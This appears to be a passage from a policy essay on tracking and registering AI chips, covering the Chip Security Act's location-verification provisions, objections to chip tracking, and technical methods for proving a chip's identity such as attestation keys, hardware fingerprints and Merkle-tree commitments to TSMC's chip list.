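Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and Foster and three other members introduced a House version six days later. The bill called for a location verification mechanism on advanced chips subject to export controls. It left more intrusive measures, such as remotely slowing a chip, to a later study. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticised the draft for not specifying how officials would verify a chip's location if someone broke into its secure software, or what would happen to users who faked the signals.

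The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. It would let the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of security mechanism, one of which was pings, and give the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman notes that the original deadlines were shorter and suspects that Congress extended them because of lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible".

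In June, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

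The permitted mechanisms include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a trusted company, normally one with its headquarters in the United States, that it can account for all its chips;
- ping-based location verification.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes pings as the toughest option. Under the second option, which is much closer to self-reporting, the company must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of its chips, including during repair and disposal. An American cloud company might therefore be able to comply for its foreign data centres without anyone independently measuring where the chips are. The department could impose different mechanisms on different regions and companies.

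Huizenga's amendment sets these deadlines:

| Time after enactment | Commerce Department's task |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and impose the requirement |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess possible improvements |

The first report matters because Huizenga's amendment requires mechanisms only to the extent consistent with the department's recommendations in it. The March text required them "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the amendment, if the department recommended audits and company statements instead, chips might never have to respond to a location check.

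The amendment also protects the industry. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, hardware changes or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, harmed national security interests and left a problem with foreign chips that existing export law could not solve. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

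A week before the House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act would also be in a package of changes to the Senate's version. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on 8 December. It includes the Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, as AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported.

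The Act was not yet law on 9 December. The defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee that day and then needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. If the President signed the bill in December and the deadlines in Huizenga's amendment survived the negotiations, the location requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

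### Uses for a regulator of training runs

The most useful provision in Huizenga's amendment for enforcing training-run rules would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of the covered chips, including each chip's location and current end-user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding chips for export. It could also verify for itself who owned an exported chip and where it was.

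With these powers, the department could build much of a chip registry for American-designed chips abroad. It could list every foreign operator with at least 7,900 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. It could also add up a company's chips across countries, so that an owner with 4,000 in Japan and 4,000 in Malaysia would still be on the list. Failed pings would show which entries needed checking. But the amendment permits the department to keep this record without requiring it to, and a department interested only in smuggling might collect less.

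The record would be much less useful for checking American developers, because the amendment does not direct the department to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. xAI's cluster in Memphis could therefore stay outside the system, and a developer could exceed the Californian and New York thresholds on domestic chips without creating an entry in an export record.

European regulators have a different problem, because the amendment does not give the EU's AI Office access to the Commerce Department's records. American chips in European data centres would count as exports, so the department could record them. If a developer passed the EU's threshold on a cluster in Ireland, the department might know exactly who operated the cluster, but the AI Office would have no access to that record.

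Even with access, the AI Office would need past entries as well as current ones. A list of current end-users would not help it investigate a run that ended six months earlier if the developer had since sold its chips. The department would have to keep a dated history of each chip, including changes of ownership that pings cannot detect.

The Act penalises breaches of export law, and its checks are designed to find chips in the wrong place. A developer that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP in an approved foreign data centre, with every chip at its registered address, would pass every check even if it never told any AI regulator about the model.

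Some export control proposals would also collect information about how chips are used. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests allowing companies to export more chips if the chips have stronger security features. One possible feature is metering, which would detect breaches of the rules without revealing sensitive data. If a meter recorded how much computation a chip had done, a regulator could compare the total with the runs the developer had declared.

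## The case against tagging and tracking chips

Most objections to chip tracking come from the debate over the Chip Security Act, so they mainly concern location verification. Opponents have said much less about identifiers. Many chips already have one, and an owner can report it to a registry without giving anyone access to the chip.

Some opponents worry most about remote control, which would let someone other than the owner stop a chip from working. According to Reuters, Bill Foster originally wanted regulators to write rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act left out the second part. Bot Mutiny reported that Foster told MIT Technology Review he would propose it again in 2027, in a bill requiring a chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. An argument against such a licence may not apply to a registry, so it matters which measure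 each objection is about.

### Feasibility at full scale

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In an earlier letter, quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, trade associations complained that nobody had validated the technology "at a global deployment scale". Engineers have demonstrated pings on H100s, but a regulator would have to deal with millions of chips, including some whose owners could spend months tampering with them. Many data centres are also "air-gapped", meaning their machines have little or no connection to the internet, and an offline chip can't answer a ping. The associations wanted the US standards institute, NIST, to study the technology before Congress required it.

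False alarms would be a problem at that scale. Suppose officials ping 10 million chips every day and one in 10,000 fails to answer for an innocent reason. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day, far more than anyone could investigate. Officials could wait until a chip had been silent for three days, which would remove nearly all of these false alarms if the failures were independent. But a power cut or a broken network link silences a whole building at once, which looks the same to officials as the theft of every server in it.

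Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argued in Tech Policy Press that owners could also route pings through proxy networks or disable them. But a proxy without the chip's secret key only adds delay, and a chip that stops replying goes on the list for inspection. Hoefer's stronger objection is that honest companies would pay for the system and report the false positives, while experienced smugglers looked for ways around it.

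Supporters reply that the industry knows the technology works. Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia is weak evidence, since he sponsors the bill, nothing was in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia describing software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop", and independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

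Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the software lets customers prove their chips' identity and location, that its records feed into audits by BIS, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The software estimates location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers get it free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

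Nvidia, the largest chip designer, is making its customers use the technology, so it is hard to call it untested. But 100,000 chips are only 1% of 10 million, and Nvidia has not shown how well the software holds up against an owner trying to defeat it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive said the software would help detect smuggling but that no company could stop smuggling alone. The office of Senator Cotton, one of the bill's sponsors, has also conceded that "no tool is foolproof".

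The Act also accommodates air-gapped sites by permitting audits and company statements in place of pings. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. If pings proved unworkable, the Commerce Department would not have to require them. This makes the Act easier to defend but less useful to a regulator of training runs. A developer hiding a large run has a strong reason to keep its cluster off the internet, and the regulator would then have to rely on inspectors.

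Inspectors can be useful even when an owner resists. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said the company stopped selling to Singapore-based Megaspeed in June 2025 because, during visits to its data centres, Megaspeed seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintains that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. But with a register of the identifiers of the chips sold to Megaspeed, Nvidia's inspectors would have known which chips to ask for.

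The sides also disagree about whether smuggling is serious enough to justify tracking chips. In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had, according to Bot Mutiny. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Both claims could be true, but even if 450,000 chips are a small part of China's total, they could complete 57 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year if each were as fast as an H100. Export control officials care most about a country's total computing power, whereas a developer could evade rules on training runs with one undeclared cluster.

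### Back doors, kill switches and foreign buyers

Nvidia's most forceful objection is about security. In August 2025 the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable the system remotely. Reber argues that either would create a single point of failure, because an attacker who learned to use it could reach every chip that had it.

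The post's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government arranged to have access to the keys so that it could read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and the government dropped it after a public backlash. A security flaw in a kill switch could do more harm than one in a chip registry, because someone who stole the key could turn chips off rather than just learn where they were.

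China's reaction showed that even a proposal to track chips could quickly damage trust. At the end of July 2025, when the Chip Security Act was only a bill, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss alleged security risks in the H20 and American work on location tracking, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia had made the H20 for China to comply with US export controls. China's internet regulator demanded documents about a supposed back door in the chip, but Nvidia denied that one existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

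Beijing's hostility is unsurprising, since the Act is meant solely to keep chips out of China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy, which complained in July 2026 that the Act and two other bills would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The embassy was objecting to American export policy in general and said little about how tracking works.

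Losing buyers in friendly countries is a bigger worry for Nvidia. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but warns that a government mandate would make the American AI industry look as if Washington controlled it. A cloud company in Malaysia might accept Nvidia's software as an ordinary anti-theft tool but resent it if an American law required it. The company could then buy from a Chinese supplier such as Huawei.

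The best reply is that the Act states it may not be read as requiring security mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the Act forbids such mechanisms, but the clause it quotes only says that the Act doesn't require them. CSIS found somewhat stronger protection in the 2025 draft, which ruled out features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

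A ping also does much less than a back door. It does not need to read the owner's data or slow the chip, and a chip that fails a check can keep working. Nvidia wrote in its post that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A legally required ping would not be optional, so the quotation doesn't settle whether it would count as a back door, but it suggests that Nvidia objected mainly to controls built permanently into the hardware.

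Opponents can still argue that one measure may lead to another. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the 2025 bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches, and Foster's plan for operating licences shows that at least one sponsor wants to go further. Congress would need to pass another law to require such licences, and opponents could fight that law separately. Engineers could also make remote control harder to add later by keeping the location software separate from the firmware that starts the chip.

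Some American companies disagree with the critics about sales. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter from six companies that expected the Act to bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions". They argued that stronger checks would assure customers and manufacturers that they were obeying the export rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that officials who can't track chips may have to block shipments to whole regions where smuggling is a risk. If a Malaysian company could prove that its chips had stayed in Malaysia, American officials would have less reason to block further shipments to it.

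Neither forecast has much evidence yet, but Nvidia's new rule for foreign neoclouds may provide some. If many of these companies switch to other suppliers in 2027, the warnings about lost customers will look more convincing, although a company's own rule may cause less resentment than a government's.

These security arguments barely apply to a registry of identifiers, because its operator cannot use a serial number to log in to a chip or switch it off. Foreign buyers might still object to an American agency holding the records.

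### Commercial secrets and state power

An identifier alone reveals almost nothing about a company. But once a registry links it to an owner, a place and a date, someone with access could see how fast a company was expanding, which suppliers it used and where it kept its most valuable equipment. If the registry also recorded who rented the chips, as OHGOOD would, they could see a cloud company's biggest customers.

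If a developer's registry entry grew from 7,900 H100s to 48,000 in one quarter, a regulator would conclude that the developer could now finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 60 days instead of a year. A competitor that saw the entry would conclude the same and might bring forward its own plans. The registry can't easily omit the chip count to keep it from competitors, because the regulator needs it.

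Governments also have secrets to protect. Hoefer warned in Tech Policy Press that tracking chips worldwide could expose sensitive sites instead of making them safer. He was writing about location signals, but a hacker who stole a registry would also get a list of addresses. An enemy could use the list to choose targets for sabotage or to estimate how much computing power a country's armed forces had. States might therefore demand exemptions for military chips, as they often do for military equipment, and the exempt chips would go uncounted.

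The people who run the registry could also misuse it. A government that knows who owns every large cluster could threaten a company that has criticised it, favour a political ally when it approves transfers, or find out which foreign competitors are gaining ground. The danger is greater if the same agency can withhold new chips, since it would then have both the information and the means to punish.

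The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that operators already monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, and that a chip's approximate location is less sensitive than its power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model. It also says that, under the Act, companies would keep the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

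That second assurance is weaker than it appears, since Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of exported chips. A regulator enforcing training-run rules would need at least as much data, because it can't list possible developers from data it never receives. A registry for those rules therefore can't be defended as anti-smuggling tracking can, on the grounds that companies hold the data and report only problems.

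Better replies to this objection concern the registry's design. A registry that covered only owners with enough chips for a large training run could leave out universities and small companies. But the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would expose far more of them than enforcing current laws on training would require. The registry could also log every search, so that an auditor could see who had looked up a company and why.

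Cryptography could hide the contents of some entries. For each chip, the owner would combine the identifier, the address and a secret random number, and send the registry only a digital fingerprint of the combination. If an inspector later picked that entry, the owner would reveal the three items, and the inspector would recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the owner had not changed them. The registry could count the chips a company had declared without learning where they were. But two companies could register the same chip without anyone noticing, since their fingerprints would differ, so owners might need to disclose the identifiers and hide only the addresses.

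Publishing everything, as OHGOOD proposes, would prevent one government from monopolising the information, but competitors and saboteurs could see it too. Restricting access would protect companies from one another but leave them more exposed to whoever ran the registry. This exposure is the objection to chip tracking that applies most directly to identifiers, and careful design can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

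### Chips as a weakening point of control

Other critics think governments are regulating the wrong thing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US policy treats chips as a permanent chokepoint even though developers increasingly improve their models in other ways. DeepSeek, for example, used better memory management and synthetic data and released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The article adds that smaller models are becoming more useful, and that countries can gain more from spreading AI through their economies than from training the largest system. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

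This is a good argument against expecting export controls to stop Chinese AI, but it is weaker against a registry that helps enforce a threshold measured in FLOP. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, it no longer crosses California's threshold and doesn't have to publish the documents the state requires. The law may then cover the wrong models, but a chip count would still show who could reach 10^26. Legislators could lower the threshold, but because training would take less compute, an evader would need fewer chips.

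Chatham House still supports using compute controls. It accepts that export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, and it wants governments to combine several layers of control, including compute thresholds and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Somebody would have to verify whether developers obeyed those thresholds, and a registry is one way to start.

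Remote access is a more practical difficulty. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, so the chips will pass every location check. Stanciuc reported that the Commerce Department has introduced rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. A registry of owners would also miss such remote use unless it covered large rentals.

As an alternative to location tracking, Hoefer wants Congress to concentrate on who is acquiring high-end chips, how they use them and whether they are likely to divert them. A registry would provide much of the information about who acquires the chips, but finding out how they are used would require monitoring the computation. An opponent of location tracking can therefore consistently support a registry, and may even prefer one.

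### Three questions of fact

Whether a government should hold these records at all is a political choice. The dispute over whether they would help to enforce training-run rules depends on three questions that evidence could answer:

1. **Can inspectors trust a chip's identity?** Random checks and pings both assume that one chip can't pass for another. If an owner can copy a key or change a serial number, a chip that has left the building may still appear to be there.
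2. **Can the count be nearly complete?** A registry that recorded 99% of 10 million H100s would miss 100,000, enough for a dozen year-long runs of 10^26 FLOP. To rule out even one such run by counting alone, it would have to miss fewer than 7,900, or about 0.08%.
3. **Does a count reveal training?** Supporters expect a list of large owners to tell a regulator whom to question. Critics reply that the same 8,000 chips could be training a new model or serving an old one, and that the list would look identical in both cases.

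## Can a chip's identity be faked or erased?

An owner who could give a chip's identity to a substitute could sell the real chip abroad and still pass random checks and location pings. A chip whose identity has been erased still works, but officials who later seize it cannot look up who held it last.

There are four main kinds of identifier. The table lists them from the weakest to the one that is strongest in principle.

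| Identifier | What it records | Who can read it | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The maker's number for the part | Anyone who can see the chip | The label shows that number |
| ECID in one-time fuses | Production lot, wafer and position on the wafer | Anyone with a reader and the maker's instructions | The circuit returned that number |
| Private key with a maker's certificate | A secret number unique to the chip | Nobody should be able to read the key, but others can check its signatures | A device holding that key has just replied |
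| Physical fingerprint | Tiny manufacturing differences | Whoever has the fingerprints recorded in advance | A device that behaves like the recorded chip has just replied |

### Printed numbers and ECIDs

Packaging plants mark each finished chip with a barcode, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*. A printed code helps an inspector find the right chip among thousands, but it does little to prevent fraud. Counterfeiters routinely erase the markings on cheap chips and print new ones to sell the chips as better models. IEEE-USA InSight describes a Florida company that sold more than $15 million worth of re-marked chips to the US Defense Department.

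An electronic chip ID (ECID) is harder to change because it is inside the silicon. The factory writes it into tiny fuses while testing the wafer, before cutting it into chips. In 2013 the engineering association IEEE published a standard way to read ECIDs through a circuit board's test connections. An inspector can do this without opening the chip, using tools that cost less than $250.

A fuse can be blown but not restored. Suppose an intact fuse represents 0 and a blown one represents 1. Someone could turn the identifier 0101 into 0111 by blowing the third fuse, but could not turn it into 0011, because the second fuse is already blown. Spoiling an ECID is therefore much easier than replacing it with a chosen number. Writing an arbitrary number would require rebuilding part of the circuit, which would probably leave traces that a laboratory could find.

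An ECID's main weakness is that it never changes, so anyone who has read it once can repeat it. Reading it directly from the chip gives an inspector useful evidence, but a list of ECIDs emailed by the owner proves nothing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* warns that people can duplicate or tamper with ECIDs unless the design prevents it. Inspectors also may not always be able to read the chip directly, because the H100 disables its test port in "confidential" mode, which protects customers' data from the machine's operator.

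### How an H100 proves its identity

A chip signs its reply to a location ping with a secret key, called a private key. The chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it.

According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia gives each H100 its own pair of keys, one private and one public. The factory burns the private key into the chip's fuses, destroys all other copies of it, and keeps the public key. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed digital document that links the public key to that chip. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports, based on Nvidia's patents, that only one security processor on the chip can read the private key.

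A regulator could check an H100 with a slightly extended version of Nvidia's own procedure:

1. The regulator's server generates a random number of at least 128 bits, which has more than 10^38 possible values.
2. The owner's computer passes the number to the chip.
3. The chip adds the number to a report on its firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key, which its permanent identity key has certified.
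4. The owner's computer returns the report with a chain of five certificates, leading from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate.
5. The server checks every signature in the chain. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so the owner cannot substitute a false one, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the others.
6. The server checks the signature on the report and confirms that the report contains the number from step 1.
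7. The server looks up the chip in the registry to see who should have it.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old reply, as it does in a location ping, so a key is a much stronger identifier than an ECID.

The check still doesn't show which physical chip replied. An inspector standing beside a server could receive a valid signature from a machine in another room or country. Inspectors should therefore connect their own equipment to the chip, and a remote regulator would need to time the signals as well. Nvidia also designed the procedure for confidential mode, which requires a compatible host processor and can be switched off by the owner, so a regulator would have to make that mode compulsory.

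The regulator must also trust Nvidia's factory and its certificates. If Nvidia kept a copy of a private key, or a government forced it to certify a false key, every signature would still look correct. The American government might accept that risk, but the Chinese government probably would not.

A genuine chip that works normally can also fail the check. NVIDIA warned customers that some of its memory repairs permanently blow fuses in chips of the H100's generation, which changes the measurements in the chip's report and can make verification fail. A regulator should treat an unexpected measurement differently from an invalid signature, since the owner may only have had the chip repaired.

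### Fingerprinting 24 chips

A key stolen from a chip works in any computer. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids storing a key by deriving an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences. In one common version, the chip reads a small block of memory just after it powers on. Each cell tends to start as either 0 or 1, depending on random differences between its transistors, so the block produces a pattern specific to that chip. A few cells vary from one start to the next, and error-correction software removes this noise. According to *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), the pattern is harder to extract than a stored secret because it exists only while the chip is running.

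Ordinary software can also detect differences between GPUs. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could use these differences to distinguish devices that earlier methods could not tell apart. The paper presented this as a threat to privacy, but a regulator could use the same effect to recognise AI chips.

Tee and Happel tested this on data-centre chips for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their program makes a GPU's many processing units race to add 1 to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, and the resulting order differs slightly from chip to chip. The program takes an input called a seed, which determines the delays and which part of each unit takes part, so the same chip produces a different fingerprint for each seed.

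Before selling a chip, the maker would run the program on it with many secret seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. A server could later send the chip one of those seeds and compare the new fingerprint with the stored one. The server would use each seed only once, so the owner could not reuse an old reply.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s, a later version of the H100, and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They stored the fingerprints from eight of every ten runs and used the other two as tests. When they matched each test run to the most similar stored fingerprint, they identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took two test runs from a chip and used the better match, they were right every time.

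This is a good result for software that needs no new hardware, but a sample of 24 chips is far too small to show that the method would work worldwide. Even for the perfect score, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 98.5%. If 1.5% of checks on 10 million chips were wrong, a regulator would misidentify 150,000 of them. The risk of two chips looking alike also rises quickly with scale, because 24 chips form 276 possible pairs while 10 million form about 50 trillion.

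A regulator's task would also be harder than the one in the experiment. The software always chose the closest stored fingerprint, so it would have matched even an unregistered chip to one of the 24. A regulator has to reject substitutes, so it must decide how far a chip's fingerprint can differ from the stored one. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied widely, so a strict limit would reject some genuine chips, while a loose one might accept substitutes.

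Tee and Happel did not establish that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up, lose power or move to another data centre. They acknowledge that the method is secure only if nobody can predict a chip's fingerprint without having the chip. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had learned to imitate one program's fingerprints could not be sure of passing the next check.

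Using fingerprints to verify location would be especially difficult. If a chip's owner made the program 1% faster, it would finish 29 milliseconds sooner, enough time for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 km each way. The chip could then be that much farther from the server without its reply arriving any later.

A fingerprint registry would also have to keep its records secret, unlike a list of public keys, because anyone who stole the fingerprints could answer future challenges. The maker would have to record many fingerprints before selling each chip. One check a day for five years would use 1,825 seeds. With eight recordings per seed, as in the experiment, the program would have to run on each chip for almost 12 hours.

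Keys are therefore the better choice for now, though fingerprints (PUFs) might eventually be more secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that PUFs need more research on security and feasibility. Scher and Thiergart expected reliable identity checks with either method to take one to three years to develop.

### Protecting TSMC's list of chips

Even a perfect identifier would be of little use if someone could delete the chip from the factory's records. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of chip IDs. The commitment is a short value that depends on every ID but reveals none of them.

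TSMC would calculate it with a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function to reduce data of any length to a short number. Real hash functions are complicated, but a toy version with three digits shows how the tree works:

- To hash a chip ID, multiply it by 137 and keep the last three digits.
- To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last three digits.

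Suppose TSMC has made four chips, A to D, and somebody later changes the ID of chip C from 216 to 218:

| Step | Original list | Altered list |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of A, B, C and D | 214, 215, 216, 217 | 214, 215, 218, 217 |
| Hash of each ID | 318, 455, 592, 729 | 318, 455, 866, 729 |
| A and B combined | 139 | 139 |
| C and D combined | 879 | 701 |
| Both pairs combined (the root) | 570 | 324 |

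TSMC would publish only the root, 570. An auditor who later recalculated it from the altered list would get 324 and know that someone had changed the records. In this toy version, a forger could easily find another list with the root 570, but there is no known way to do this with a good modern hash function.

TSMC could also prove that one chip was on the list without revealing the others. For chip C, it would give an inspector the hash of D, 729, and the combined hash of A and B, 139. The inspector would hash C's ID to get 592, combine that with 729 to get 879, and combine 139 with 879 to get 570. For a list of 10 million chips, TSMC would need to supply only 24 such hashes. ECIDs follow a predictable pattern, so an inspector who received D's hash could try likely IDs until one matched. To prevent this, TSMC should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

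The commitment mainly guards against insiders tampering with the list later. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing manufacturing secrets. Someone with similar access might help smugglers by deleting the records of diverted chips. Publishing a root would cost almost nothing, and nacicankaya wants TSMC to do it soon, before a dispute gives anyone a reason to doubt the list, and to publish a new one whenever it adds a batch.

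However, the proposal depends on TSMC having a complete list. nacicankaya infers that it does from normal industry practice, but TSMC has not announced this. If TSMC left out some chips before publishing the root, the calculation would still work. An inspector could show that a chip was missing from the list only after finding that chip. nacicankaya considers secret production before the first commitment far-fetched, because governments had little reason to demand it then. That argument is weaker for batches made after a treaty or strict law takes effect.

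Officials also could not tell from the root how many chips are on the list or where they went. To count AI chips, officials would need to see the entries and know which ones belonged to AI chips that had passed testing. Nobody could reconstruct a lost list from the root, so TSMC would still need secure backups.

### An owner with unlimited physical access

AI chips are kept in buildings that their owners control. Shavit notes that hardware security experts generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's attestation. Nertney lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 does not address. Nvidia built that mode largely to protect cloud customers from a dishonest data-centre operator, but a regulator has to worry about the owner, who can take chips to a laboratory and work on them for months.

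Copying keys would be a serious problem because signing takes very little computing power. One ordinary computer with 8,000 stolen keys could reply as if it were 8,000 H100s. But each H100 has a different key, so the owner would have to extract all 8,000. If a laboratory could extract one key a day, the work would take it about 22 years, or 22 laboratories about one year. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost of extracting a key, which could fall sharply once someone had developed a good method.

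Shavit proposes tamper evidence, which makes damage to a chip hard to hide but does not stop an owner from attacking it. Most physical attacks damage the chip or its packaging, and inspectors could look for this damage in a random sample of chips. They would also notice if a chip was missing but its key was still producing responses.

Sampling can work even if inspectors miss a lot of tampering. Suppose an owner has tampered with 8,000 of its 100,000 chips:

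| Share of tampered chips that inspectors recognise | Inspections for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| All | 28 |
| Half | 57 |
| One in ten | 287 |

Tamper evidence could therefore be quite unreliable and still expose an owner who needed thousands of chips for a training run. But if the owner found a way to tamper with chips without leaving a visible trace, no number of inspections would help.

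Engineers can protect a chip's identity by strengthening its packaging. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares tamper-evident enclosures, which show signs of tampering, and tamper-responsive ones, which react to it. The tamper-evident kind is simpler, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, but it works only if somebody inspects it. A third option derives the chip's secret key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) in the enclosure, so that breaking the enclosure would corrupt the key.

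*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an enclosure that erases the chip's private key when it detects tampering. The enclosure could also disable the chip permanently, but a registry would not need this, because a chip without its key would fail the next identity check and its owner would have to explain why. Accidental damage could also erase the key, so a regulator would need a way to inspect and re-register honest owners' chips.

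The right level of protection depends on who might cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes between commercial companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states. It recommends aiming for reliable evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than for chips that are impossible to tamper with. That standard seems reasonable for companies subject to California's or the EU's rules, because a company that cheated would have to hide damage to thousands of chips from inspectors and its own staff.

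*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that existing tamper protection may not be good enough for a treaty between rival states, where the stakes are so high. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that security features inside AI chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair without a major effort, which might mean replacing millions of chips. It suggests putting verification equipment outside the AI chip, so that engineers can improve either without redesigning the other.

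### Dies, servers and chips from other makers

A registry also has to specify which object each entry describes. Nvidia's identity key is on the die, the barcode is on the package, and the server has its own serial number. If a technician replaces two of a server's eight GPUs, the server's number stays the same, so a registry that listed only servers would lose track of the two removed chips, even if they still worked.

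Listing dies avoids this problem but makes products harder to count. Nvidia's B200 has two processor dies in one package, so officials could mistake one product for two. The registry should therefore record each die and link it to its package, board and server. Nvidia's hardware could provide some of this information. The switches that connect GPUs inside a server have their own identities, and their reports can include identifiers for the connected GPUs, according to Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims*. If the GPU identifiers in those reports changed without a repair report, a regulator would have reason to ask why.

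Nvidia's identity checks cover more than the H100. Its *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the H800 and H20 as supporting confidential mode, and its *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* uses the same procedure for the newer Blackwell chips. Other companies' products may need different procedures. AMD's main attestation system, SEV-SNP, is mostly on the server's CPU, so a regulator could verify the CPU without learning which AI chips were beside it.

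Google, AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft have agreed to use Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that protects its keys and checks its firmware. Shavit argues that open designs help foreign inspectors look for back doors. The inspectors would still need to confirm that the factory had built the published design. TSMC makes AI chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so a commitment to its list could cover all three companies even if their chips' keys worked differently.

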